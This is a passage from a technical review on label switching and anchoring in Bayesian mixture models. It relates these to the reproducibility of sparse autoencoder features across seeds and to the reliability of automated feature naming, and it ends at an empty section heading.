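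All four methods give similar results for the slowest and fastest groups, which stand apart from the rest. The results differ most for component 2. Stephens's relabelling gives it almost the same mean as component 3, but with a spread of 10.5. Both anchor models put its mean near 17, with a spread of about 2. Kunkel and Peruggia think this is probably because both models anchored component 2 to the same galaxy, at 16.084.

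Kunkel and Peruggia attribute the large spread after relabelling to a distribution with two peaks. Empty components probably contribute too. In some draws from an exchangeable mixture, a component has no observations, so its mean comes straight from the prior, which had a standard deviation of 52. An anchored component always has at least one observation. Some of the extra precision in the table may therefore come from the assumption that a group exists near 16, rather than from better use of the data. They also say it is hard to tell whether clear separation is a necessary result for groups that overlap this much.

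Estimated α was above 0.998 for both anchor models. Choosing the anchors took 10.5 seconds with anchored EM and 13.8 with minimum entropy, while relabelling took 658 seconds with Stephens's algorithm and 123 with the data-based one. When Kunkel and Peruggia repeated the analysis with six components for the 2020 journal version, both anchoring methods were still faster than Stephens's algorithm but slower than the data-based one. Anchored EM took 12 seconds and minimum entropy 59, compared with 183 for Stephens's algorithm and 9 for the data-based one.

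The six-component analysis also shows that the choice of anchors can change which group of galaxies a label refers to. Anchored EM put the mean of component 5 at 25.4. The minimum-entropy method, which had picked an anchor for component 5 in the fast cluster, close to the anchor of component 6, put the mean at 31.5. Estimated α was above 0.9999 in both cases, so each set of anchors fixed the label "5" almost perfectly.

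Nobody knows the true components of the galaxy data, so the 2020 version adds simulated samples. One has four equally common groups with means −3, −1, 1 and 3, which overlap heavily. Another has five groups, with means 19, 19, 23, 29 and 33, and the two groups at 19 differ in spread. Kunkel and Peruggia also included "oracle" anchors, the observations closest to each group's true median, which a real analyst could not identify. The errors below are the absolute errors in the estimated means, summed over the components.

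| Method | Four groups: α | Four groups: error | Five groups: α | Five groups: error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle anchors | 0.947 | 0.45 | 0.500 | 0.14 |
| Anchored EM | 0.972 | 0.06 | 1.000 | 1.82 |
| Minimum entropy | 0.996 | 1.79 | 0.978 | 14.94 |
| Stephens's relabelling | – | 2.88 | – | 1.16 |
| Data-based relabelling | – | 2.42 | – | 1.69 |
| Increasing means | – | 1.01 | – | 3.53 |

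Anchored EM did far better than relabelling on the four overlapping groups and slightly worse on the five groups. A higher α did not mean a smaller error. Among the anchor models for the four groups, the one with the highest α had the largest error. For the five groups, the oracle anchors had the smallest error, but their α was only 0.5 because two groups share a median of 19, and anchors placed there can't distinguish the wide group from the narrow one. This doesn't affect the estimated means, since both true means are 19, but the model also gave the two groups nearly the same spread, about 1.4, when the true values were 2.2 and 1.

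The minimum-entropy model, with its error of 14.94, attached labels firmly to the wrong groups. It estimated the means as 18.9, 23.0, 29.0, 33.0 and 33.8. It merged the two groups at 19 into component 1 and split the group at 33 between components 4 and 5, so components 2, 3 and 4 each shifted to the next group along. Kunkel and Peruggia explain that this method tends to choose observations in thinly populated regions where neighbouring groups begin to overlap. Such observations help distinguish one labelling from another but are poor examples of their groups. They conclude that an anchor must lie where its own component has a reasonable density.

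### Why only one or two anchors per component?

An analyst can't use fit to the data to decide when to stop adding anchors. Kunkel and Peruggia prove that, with equal weights, adding an anchor never worsens the best achievable fit, even if every observation ends up anchored. They measure fit by the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. For any unanchored observation, the current model's marginal likelihood is the average over the $k$ models that anchor that observation to each component in turn, so at least one of those models must fit at least as well as the current one.

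Anchoring every observation can badly exaggerate the distance between overlapping groups. For example, two equally common groups might have unit variance and means 0.25 apart. If the anchors assign all observations below the midpoint to one component and all those above it to the other, the averages of the two halves in a large sample will be about 1.6 apart, more than six times the true distance.

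Kunkel and Peruggia looked for this effect by measuring how well anchor models predict new data. In one simulation, they varied the distance between the means of two groups, drew 1,000 data sets of ten observations at each distance, and used between two and ten anchors in total. Adding anchors improved prediction slightly when the means were 2.75 apart, but made it worse when they were 0.25 apart.

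Another simulation in the 2020 version used larger samples and one to 12 anchors per component. When anchored EM chose the anchors, adding more made prediction noticeably worse for the four overlapping groups, slightly worse for the five groups, and slightly better for a pair of groups that differed only in spread. One and two anchors performed about equally well in every case. Kunkel and Peruggia therefore recommend one or two per component.

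This advice applies mainly to anchors that an algorithm has guessed. The same simulation also tested anchors drawn at random from the true members of each group. Adding more of these made little difference to prediction for the four and five groups, but made it worse for the pair that differed only in spread. Adding more anchors spaced evenly across each true group improved prediction slightly. The damage in the overlapping groups therefore seems to come from wrong or unrepresentative anchors, so someone with many correct and varied labels has less reason to limit how many they use.

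### What does a fixed label refer to?

Anchors chosen by an algorithm determine which group "component 2" refers to, but they don't describe that group. Kunkel and Peruggia's analysis of falls is an example. It used data from 154 trials in which a volunteer wearing an accelerometer simulated falls or performed everyday activities. The researchers summarised each trial by three measures of acceleration. They then fitted five components, using anchored EM to choose two anchors for each, and estimated α to be above 0.9999.

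Falling forward after a trip belonged to component 2 with probability 0.94, stumbling without falling with probability 0.96, and going up and down stairs quickly with probability 0.80. Many sideways and backward falls went to component 4 instead. "Falls" would therefore be a poor name for component 2, and something like "violent movements" might be better. The researchers knew which trials were falls, but they used this knowledge only to interpret the components after fitting. The component numbers also changed between their two analyses. Slowly sitting down and getting up belonged to component 5 in the 2018 analysis and to component 1 in the 2020 one, which used slightly different data and priors.

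The way an algorithm selects anchors can also change what the groups are. Kunkel and Peruggia (2019), in *Statistical inference with anchored Bayesian mixture of regressions models*, studied the relation between brain mass and body mass in 100 species of mammals. They fitted three regression lines, each with three anchor species, and compared three ways to choose the anchors:

- Anchored EM applied to the regression lines themselves picked species that lay almost exactly on three lines.
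- Anchored EM applied to clusters in the scatterplot picked tight clumps of species with similar brains and bodies.
- A method based on influence started from a single regression line, grouped the species whose removal would change the fit in similar ways, and picked representatives of each group.

All three methods found a component in which brain mass rises unusually steeply with body mass. But component 3, broadly the species with small brains for their size, had 41 species with the first set of anchors, six with the second and 31 with the third. Kunkel and Peruggia conclude that the similarities among a component's anchors strongly influence what kind of group it becomes. One anchor chosen by the regression method lay almost exactly where two of the lines cross, and it stayed in component 1 only because it was an anchor.

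The data also included each species' taxonomic order, such as primates or rodents. Kunkel and Peruggia ignored the orders when they chose anchors to fix the labels before fitting. Afterwards, they used the orders to see what the components contained and, in effect, to name them.

If a zoologist had anchored known primates to component 1, the component would have had a human concept as its intended meaning from the start, but it might not have matched that concept. In all three fits, the steep component included 14 of the 21 primates and all three whales and dolphins, while the other seven primates fell in a different component. Primate anchors might therefore have produced a component of large-brained mammals labelled "primates".

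## Is a learned dictionary arbitrary in the same way?

A sampler can switch the labels of a mixture because it draws many parameter settings. Training an SAE produces only one, so the feature at position 1 stays there whenever someone uses the dictionary. The arbitrariness appears only when someone trains the SAE again with a different random seed, which determines its starting weights. The new feature 1 may then be unrelated to the old one.

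A researcher can try to match the features of two dictionaries by similarity and carry the names across, much as a relabelling algorithm matches the components of two draws. This would be enough if only the numbering changed between runs, but in practice matching works for some features and fails for many others.

### Matching features between runs

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only their seeds differed. To pair the features of two SAEs, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. The same assignment problem arises in Stephens's relabelling. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle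 between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Paulo and Belrose ran the matching twice, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time, and only 42% of the features passed. The similarities fell into two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs, so most of the features that failed were not near misses. The shared fraction hardly changed when each feature could take its nearest neighbour in the other SAE, so the one-to-one rule doesn't explain the low overlap.

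Two larger SAEs, each with about 131,000 features and trained on a layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, overlapped even less, sharing only 30% of their features. On Pythia, increasing the number of features, or the number that could fire at once, reduced the overlap, while longer training raised it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. The share of features without a counterpart fell only slowly as more runs were added. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would never have one.

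A feature without a counterpart in the other run can still have a convincing name. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and use the description to pick out texts that activate it. One description, abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, was right 86.5% of the time. The feature's partner in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. The name may accurately describe the inputs that activate the feature. But someone who had trained the SAE with the other seed might never have proposed it, which makes it harder to believe that the feature is one of the model's own units.

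### Which features come back?

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature in a reference run, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The table compares three kinds of SAE, each with 16,384 features and similar numbers of active features. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each feature.

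| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable type of SAE also has the highest reconstruction error, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone would favour the least reproducible dictionary in the table.

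Unstable features matter less to the model's predictions. Because they fire less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable feature. Removing the stable features still worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token prediction much more. Stable features also respond more often to phrases and grammatical roles. Automatic descriptions mention a "substring" for 38.9% of unstable features and 11.3% of stable ones.

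Measuring recurrence also reveals a failure that good descriptions can hide. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, feature descriptions could still score highly, but the stable fraction fell sharply.

Longer training makes dictionaries from different seeds more alike, but this takes far longer than the loss curve suggests. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Liu trained TopK SAEs on a small model that does arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when two dictionaries from different seeds were still no more alike than random ones. Their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at an average cosine of 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Liu found the same delay in three Pythia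 models. Someone who stops training when the loss flattens may therefore get a dictionary that reconstructs well but still depends largely on its seed. Even very long training may not remove this dependence. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable fraction of the TopK SAEs levelled off near 8% after ten billion tokens.

### Different directions in the same space

Two runs can describe the same region equally well without sharing any directions. The miniature dictionary from earlier has three directions 120° apart in a plane. If the activations are spread evenly around the plane instead of clustering along those directions, turning the whole dictionary by 60° leaves the average loss unchanged. Each old direction is then 60° from its nearest new neighbour, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature has a match at the 0.7 threshold, however the features are renumbered.

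Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability arises this way. The unstable features from different runs lie in nearly the same subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the whole space. To check that this could produce what they saw, they built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. They recovered the other 20 directions poorly, and the features for them reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't prove every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

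The analogy with mixtures is weaker here, because different SAE runs can reach answers that are not copies of each other. The symmetry of a mixture gives $k!$ copies of one answer, which relabelling can bring together. A researcher who trains a single SAE may therefore miss a description of the data that differs in more than its labels, a risk that Jasra and colleagues saw in a sampler that never switches labels.

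### When is a dictionary unique?

Mathematicians have proved that sparse data can determine everything about a dictionary except the order and scale of its directions. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) assumes that each example is a combination of at most $k$ of $m$ fixed directions. Its main condition, the spark condition, is that no two different codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries produce the same vector. The miniature dictionary satisfies this for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$, because one unit of the French direction plus one of the legal-language direction gives the same vector as minus one unit of the code direction.

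The proof is easy to follow when $k = 1$. Every example then lies on one of $m$ lines through the origin. Any other dictionary that reconstructs the examples with one active feature each needs a direction along every line. If it also has $m$ directions, it has exactly one per line, so it is the original dictionary with its directions reordered and rescaled. Hillar and Sommer prove the same result for larger $k$, given enough examples of every combination of $k$ directions.

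An SAE trained on a language model is unlikely to meet these conditions. Its reconstructions are not exact, and nobody knows the true number of directions, if there is one. The theorem also needs an enormous amount of data. In one version, $k + 1$ random examples of each combination are enough, which makes

$$N = (k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

examples in total. With 131,072 directions, this is about 26 billion examples for $k = 2$ and 1.5 quadrillion for $k = 3$, while real SAEs often have dozens of active features. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, so a dictionary may be recoverable from much less.

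Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, needed far fewer examples, roughly $K \log K$ for $K$ directions, and allowed some examples not to be sparse. They studied the dictionary that minimises the L1 norm of the codes while reconstructing the data exactly. Their result covers only dictionaries with as many directions as dimensions, and the directions must be close to perpendicular. SAEs usually have many more features than dimensions. The result also shows only that the true dictionary is a local minimum of the loss, up to order and sign. Training that starts nearby can find it, but the result doesn't rule out other local minima.

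Tang and colleagues show how uniqueness can fail for SAEs. They assume that each activation is a sparse, non-negative combination of $n$ true directions, and that concepts are so rare that nearly all of the loss comes from examples with only one concept present. Write $w_i$ for the true direction of concept $i$, $W_E$ and $W_D$ for the encoder and decoder weights, and $\sigma$ for an activation function such as ReLU or TopK. Their Theorem 3.4 states that this approximate loss is zero if and only if

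$$w_i = W_D\, \sigma(W_E w_i) \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The SAE has to reconstruct each true direction, but it doesn't need a single feature that points along it. When the SAE has more features than there are true directions, many dictionaries satisfy the equations. Tang and colleagues give an example with four true directions, in which the dictionary has almost zero loss but recovers none of them.

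A smaller example shows how this can happen. Let the true directions be blue, (1, 0), and square, (0, 1), and give the SAE three features. In the correct dictionary, two features match the true directions and the third never fires. A rotated dictionary uses (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) as both its directions and its encoder weights.

| Concepts present | Activation | Code in correct dictionary | Total activity | Code in rotated dictionary | Total activity |
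| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blue | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71, 0) | 1.41 |
| Square | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, 0, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| Both | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (1.41, 0, 0) | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three examples perfectly. TopK with $k = 2$ doesn't distinguish between them, since neither ever needs more than two active features. An L1 penalty does, because it increases with total activity, and it is lower for the correct dictionary as long as the concepts usually appear separately. If more than about 41% of the examples contain both, the penalty is lower for the rotated dictionary. The theorem's loss therefore omits an important term, the penalty on activity, but adding it doesn't always select the correct dictionary.

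We also can't infer how often training ends in a bad solution from the fact that such solutions exist. Tang and colleagues prove that training could get stuck in many places. With two perpendicular concepts, for instance, one feature can fire on both while the other is dead, and no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the loss. On their artificial benchmark, however, an ordinary TopK SAE with 16,000 features and no anchors learned features that closely match 84.9% of the 1,000 true directions. Most of its features were necessarily surplus, and the theory gives no reason to expect the same surplus features in another run.

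### Can training make dictionaries agree?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers have become too pessimistic about consistency. They pair the features of two runs one-to-one and average the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on Pythia 160M, averaged 0.80. They had searched for the settings that gave the highest consistency, so this score is closer to what careful tuning can achieve than to what a typical SAE achieves.

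An average of 0.80 is consistent with the 42% overlap found on the same model. If three-quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, the average would be 0.80 even though a quarter of the features had no real counterpart. In Song and colleagues' data, about 17% of the pairs had a cosine below 0.58. A language model rated how closely the descriptions of paired features agreed in meaning. The group of pairs with the highest cosines averaged 8.3 out of 10, while no group below 0.58 averaged more than 4.2.

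Consistency also depended on how often a feature fires. The rarest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their partners, and the most frequent had 0.96. This matters for anchoring because the concepts someone wants to anchor with labels may be rare.

Tests on artificial data help to separate the causes of low agreement between runs. When the SAE had as many features as the data had true directions, agreement between TopK runs was about 0.97. When Song and colleagues gave it 160 features for 80 true directions, its match with the truth was still 0.95, but agreement between runs fell to 0.77 because several features could represent the same direction and the runs differed in which they learned. With 80 features for 800 directions, the match with the truth was 0.75 and agreement between runs was 0.60. Low agreement can therefore mean that the dictionary has more features than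 it needs, not that it has missed the true directions.

The studies disagree about which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues rank TopK SAEs above ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, but two other studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, found the reverse. Differences in how each group measured consistency and tuned its SAEs may explain part of the disagreement. In Song and colleagues' experiment, many of the ReLU features hardly ever fired, which lowered the average consistency.

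Other methods are designed to make dictionaries agree across training runs without using labels. Archetypal SAEs (Fel and colleagues, 2025) tie the directions to archetypes derived from the data. The archetypes are unlabelled, so they can stabilize a direction without giving it a meaning. Song and colleagues caution that this constraint may make the dictionary more stable but limit what it can represent.

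Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several SAEs side by side and penalised them for having different features. They call this mutual feature regularisation. The penalty is proportional to

$$1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(w_i, v_j),$$

averaged over pairs of SAEs, where $w_i$ and $v_j$ are the features of the two SAEs in a pair and $m$ is the number of features in each. The method also restarts an SAE whose early training leaves too many features inactive.

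The idea rests on a test with 512 known directions in 256 dimensions. The more closely a feature resembled one in another SAE, the more closely it tended to resemble a true direction, with a correlation of 0.625. But each SAE also had a cluster of up to about 15 features that agreed across runs and matched nothing in the data. Agreement is therefore evidence that a feature is real, but not proof. It becomes weaker evidence once training rewards it, because the two SAEs' features are no longer independent. Marks and colleagues found that their method recovered more of the true directions and removed the misleading cluster. They could check this on artificial data, but the true directions in a language model are not known.

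Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training the SAEs independently and comparing them afterwards. They pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE of the usual size with the features that had recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had more reproducible features. A researcher with enough compute for several runs can thus get a more stable dictionary without labels, although its features still need names.

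### The effect of dictionary size

In a mixture, the number of components changes what each component represents. For example, the galaxies fell into different groups with five components than with six. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied whether the same is true of SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

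They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the reconstruction got worse, the feature duplicated something already there and could replace the smaller SAE's version. They found features of both kinds, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but the larger ones did not simply add new concepts to them.

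Some features in larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with a single feature, so the pressure towards sparsity favours the combinations even though they add no information. To look for such combinations in real dictionaries, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

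Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a true set of features to find. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the data and with a suitable number of active features, larger dictionaries recover a growing list of the most common true directions. In their experiments, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in each of five larger SAEs, up to 131,072 features. A feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. This decline disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on active features had caused it.

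These results make it hard to argue that features change whenever the dictionary's size does, although 30% of the directions did not persist. The results come from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so they may not carry over to the token-by-token activations in the other experiments. Someone who ties a feature to the concept "blue" still has to decide whether blue squares should activate it, even if a larger dictionary would give them their own feature.

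### How many features can thirty anchors fix?

Kunkel and Peruggia's standard for mixtures is to place anchors in all but one component. By that standard, a dictionary of 131,072 features would need 131,071 anchors. Tang and colleagues anchored 30 of the 16,384 features in an SAE, or about 0.2%. The same 30 anchors would cover about 0.02% of the larger dictionary.

An anchor could in principle do more to settle the content of the free features than it does in a mixture. Their order can still vary, but that doesn't matter because nobody needs a particular concept to be at position 90,000. In the plane with three directions 120° apart, tying feature 1 to (1, 0) stops the whole dictionary from rotating, so the other two directions are fixed and only their numbers can be exchanged.

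In a real dictionary, the subspace that anchors would have to fix has many more dimensions than a plane. The unstable features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 spread over a subspace with about 60% as many effective dimensions as the full activation space, or several hundred. Fixing thirty directions would leave most of a subspace that size free to rotate.

Tang and colleagues' theory also suggests that anchoring has a local effect. When concepts rarely occur together, their approximate loss is a sum with one term per concept, and an anchored feature affects a term only if it fires on that concept. An anchor for French could change how the SAE represents Spanish if the French feature also fires on Spanish, but it would not help determine the features for computer code. Real concepts do occur together, so the effect may spread further in practice, and only experiments can show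 how far. Someone would still have to examine and name the unaffected features after training.

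## How are features named after training, and how reliable are the names?

A dictionary of 131,072 features is too large for people to name by hand, so language models write most of the descriptions. Bricken and colleagues published 90 dictionaries in 2023, showing which texts activate each feature and how the feature affects the model's output, but they left much of the interpretation to the reader. That year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe individual neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and measured how well each description predicted the neuron's activity. Researchers soon applied this method to SAEs, and most automated naming still follows it.

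### From examples to a scored description

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record where each feature fires and how strongly.
2. Choose passages in which the feature fires, and highlight the tokens that activate it.
3. Ask a language model, the explainer, what the passages have in common. Its answer, often a single sentence, becomes the feature's description.
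4. Give the description to another language model, the judge, together with new passages, and test whether the judge can predict where the feature fires.

Recent studies differ mainly in which passages they use to describe a feature. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) shows the explainer up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and has two language models judge each other's descriptions. *DLM-Scope* (2026) bases its descriptions on strong activations but tests them on both strong and weaker ones. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead generates descriptions from the feature's representation.

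There are three common ways to score a description. In simulation, the method Bills and colleagues used, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on every token. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat a_t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

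where a bar marks an average. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 2. A judge that predicts 0, 0, 10 and 0 scores 0.94, although it misses the weaker activation completely.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that simulation takes a lot of compute. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced two tests in 2024 that take less. In detection, the judge reads a passage and decides whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are highlighted, and the judge decides whether they match the description. Researchers often report the result as balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active passages that the judge labels active and the share of silent passages that it labels silent. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

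These tests all concern a feature's inputs, but a description can also be based on the feature's effects. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) discusses a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that steers the model with a feature, describes how the output changes, and scores the description by how well it predicts such changes. One feature can therefore have two descriptions, one based on its inputs and one on its effects. Bricken and colleagues want the two to be consistent, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

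### A name that fits only the strongest activations

Suppose a feature fires on 200 of the 10,000 tokens in a collection of texts. The ten strongest activations all come from French recipes, so the explainer calls the feature "French recipes".

| Activation | Tokens that activate the feature | Of these, in French recipes | Of these, in any French text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 20 | 19 | 20 |
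| Medium | 60 | 30 | 57 |
| Weak | 120 | 12 | 90 |
| All | 200 | 61 | 167 |

The name is right for 95% of the strong activations, only 10% of the weak ones, and 30.5% overall. The name "French" would be right for 83.5%.

A test can miss this if it uses only strong activations. Suppose the judge recognises French recipes perfectly, and none of the silent examples is a French recipe. The balanced accuracy is then ½ × (0.95 + 1), or about 0.98, if the active examples are all strong, but ½ × (0.305 + 1), or about 0.65, if they come from the whole range.

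The same test can easily overlook cases where the feature should fire but doesn't. Suppose the collection has 80 tokens from French recipes, and the feature is silent on 19 of them. If the test uses 50 silent tokens chosen at random from the 9,800 available, the chance that it includes any of the 19 is only about 9%.

Real features also become harder to interpret as their activations weaken. Paulo and Belrose tested this without using descriptions, on 105 features from SAEs for SmolLM2, a small language model. They tried to pick the one passage out of five that didn't activate a given feature. They succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% when the other four passages came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven, so most features had a pattern that people could recognise.

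In another version, all five passages activated the feature, but one came from a different part of the activation range. When four came from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, a language model picked out the weak one 51% of the time. If a feature's meaning were the same at every strength, the model should have done little better than guessing.

### Are the scores themselves reliable?

Naming scores averaged over many features are easy to reproduce. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored one SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B five times with different random seeds. The mean score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Chanin checked several other SAE benchmarks against artificial data with known directions, but could not check automated naming this way because those directions have no meaning for a language model to describe.

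Scores for individual features are much less stable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 features in each experiment, changing the texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the description. They measured reliability as the share of score variation that came from lasting differences between features, and considered anything below 0.5 poor.

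| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 and −0.05 | 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.35 and 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 and 0.44 | 0.75 and 0.85 | 0.30 and 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 and 0.93 | 0.82 and 0.93 | 0.24 and 0.27 |

The first number in each cell is for Pythia 160M and the second is for a larger model, Apertus-8B. Under simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest in another about as much as expected by chance. Someone who picks a feature because its description scored well may therefore be relying on a lucky draw. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation than the choice of SAE did.

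A judge can also do well without a good description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The active passages had 1.9 highlighted tokens on average and the silent ones 3.6. A rule that was given the number of highlights in the silent passages, and only counted highlights, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. A similar rule that wasn't given that number still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

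The data from Bills and colleagues has a comparable flaw. For 400 of their neurons, GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160, while a rule based only on the order of the passages in the file scored 0.227.

None of this proves that the judges used the shortcuts. When Chen removed the highlighting cues, one judge's scores stayed at the same level. Chen also gave a different judge ordinary passages without the cues. Its predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the right descriptions, but at only 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled between features. The descriptions therefore contain real information, though a high score alone doesn't prove it. Chen proposes counting a score as evidence only if the real description beats every rule that ignores descriptions and a shuffled description doesn't beat them all.

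### Absorption

In the French recipe example, the feature sometimes failed to activate when its name applied. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a systematic cause of such failures. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words, a task where the correct answer is never in doubt. They then trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations and looked for the SAE feature that best matched each probe.

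One feature seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of cases found, was 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with the probe (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's), but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

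Chanin and colleagues then tested which feature the model relied on. Setting the "short" feature to zero hurt the model's ability to give the right letter far more than doing the same to any other feature. After they removed the S direction from the "short" feature, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect, so the "short" feature had absorbed part of the more general one.

Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser. Suppose "starts with S" has direction (1, 0) and the specific meaning of "short" has direction (0, 1), so the word "short" has activation (1, 1).

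| Word | Activation | Code with separate features | Total activity | Code with absorption | Total activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sand" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

In the absorbed dictionary, the second feature has the direction (0.71, 0.71), so it reconstructs "short" on its own. The S feature can have encoder weights (1, −1), which give 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly, but the absorbed one has a lower L1 penalty and needs only one active feature at a time. Including the S direction in the second feature adds no reconstruction error because "short" always starts with S.

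To confirm the cause, Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one but still recovered the two unrelated concepts.

Tang and colleagues also trace absorption to hierarchies of concepts, but their explanation doesn't depend on a sparsity penalty. They show that a hierarchy can create another place where training gets stuck, with one feature covering a specific concept and another covering the remaining cases of the general one. The two explanations are compatible, because sparsity can make absorption the better solution, and training may get stuck there even when absorption isn't better.

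Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and no SAE matched the probes at recognising first letters. Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't solve the problem. SAEs with few active features tended to miss cases, and SAEs with many tended to fire on the wrong ones.

Automated naming is poorly suited to catching absorption. The explainer is given only passages in which the feature fires, all of which fit "starts with S". Random passages in which it is silent are unlikely to include "short". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder examples, in which the feature is silent but another with a similar direction fires. These should catch some failures but could easily miss this one, because the "short" feature had so little in common with the S direction. A more reliable check, which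 requires labels, is to collect words that begin with S independently of the SAE and see where the feature stays silent.

### Good descriptions of random networks

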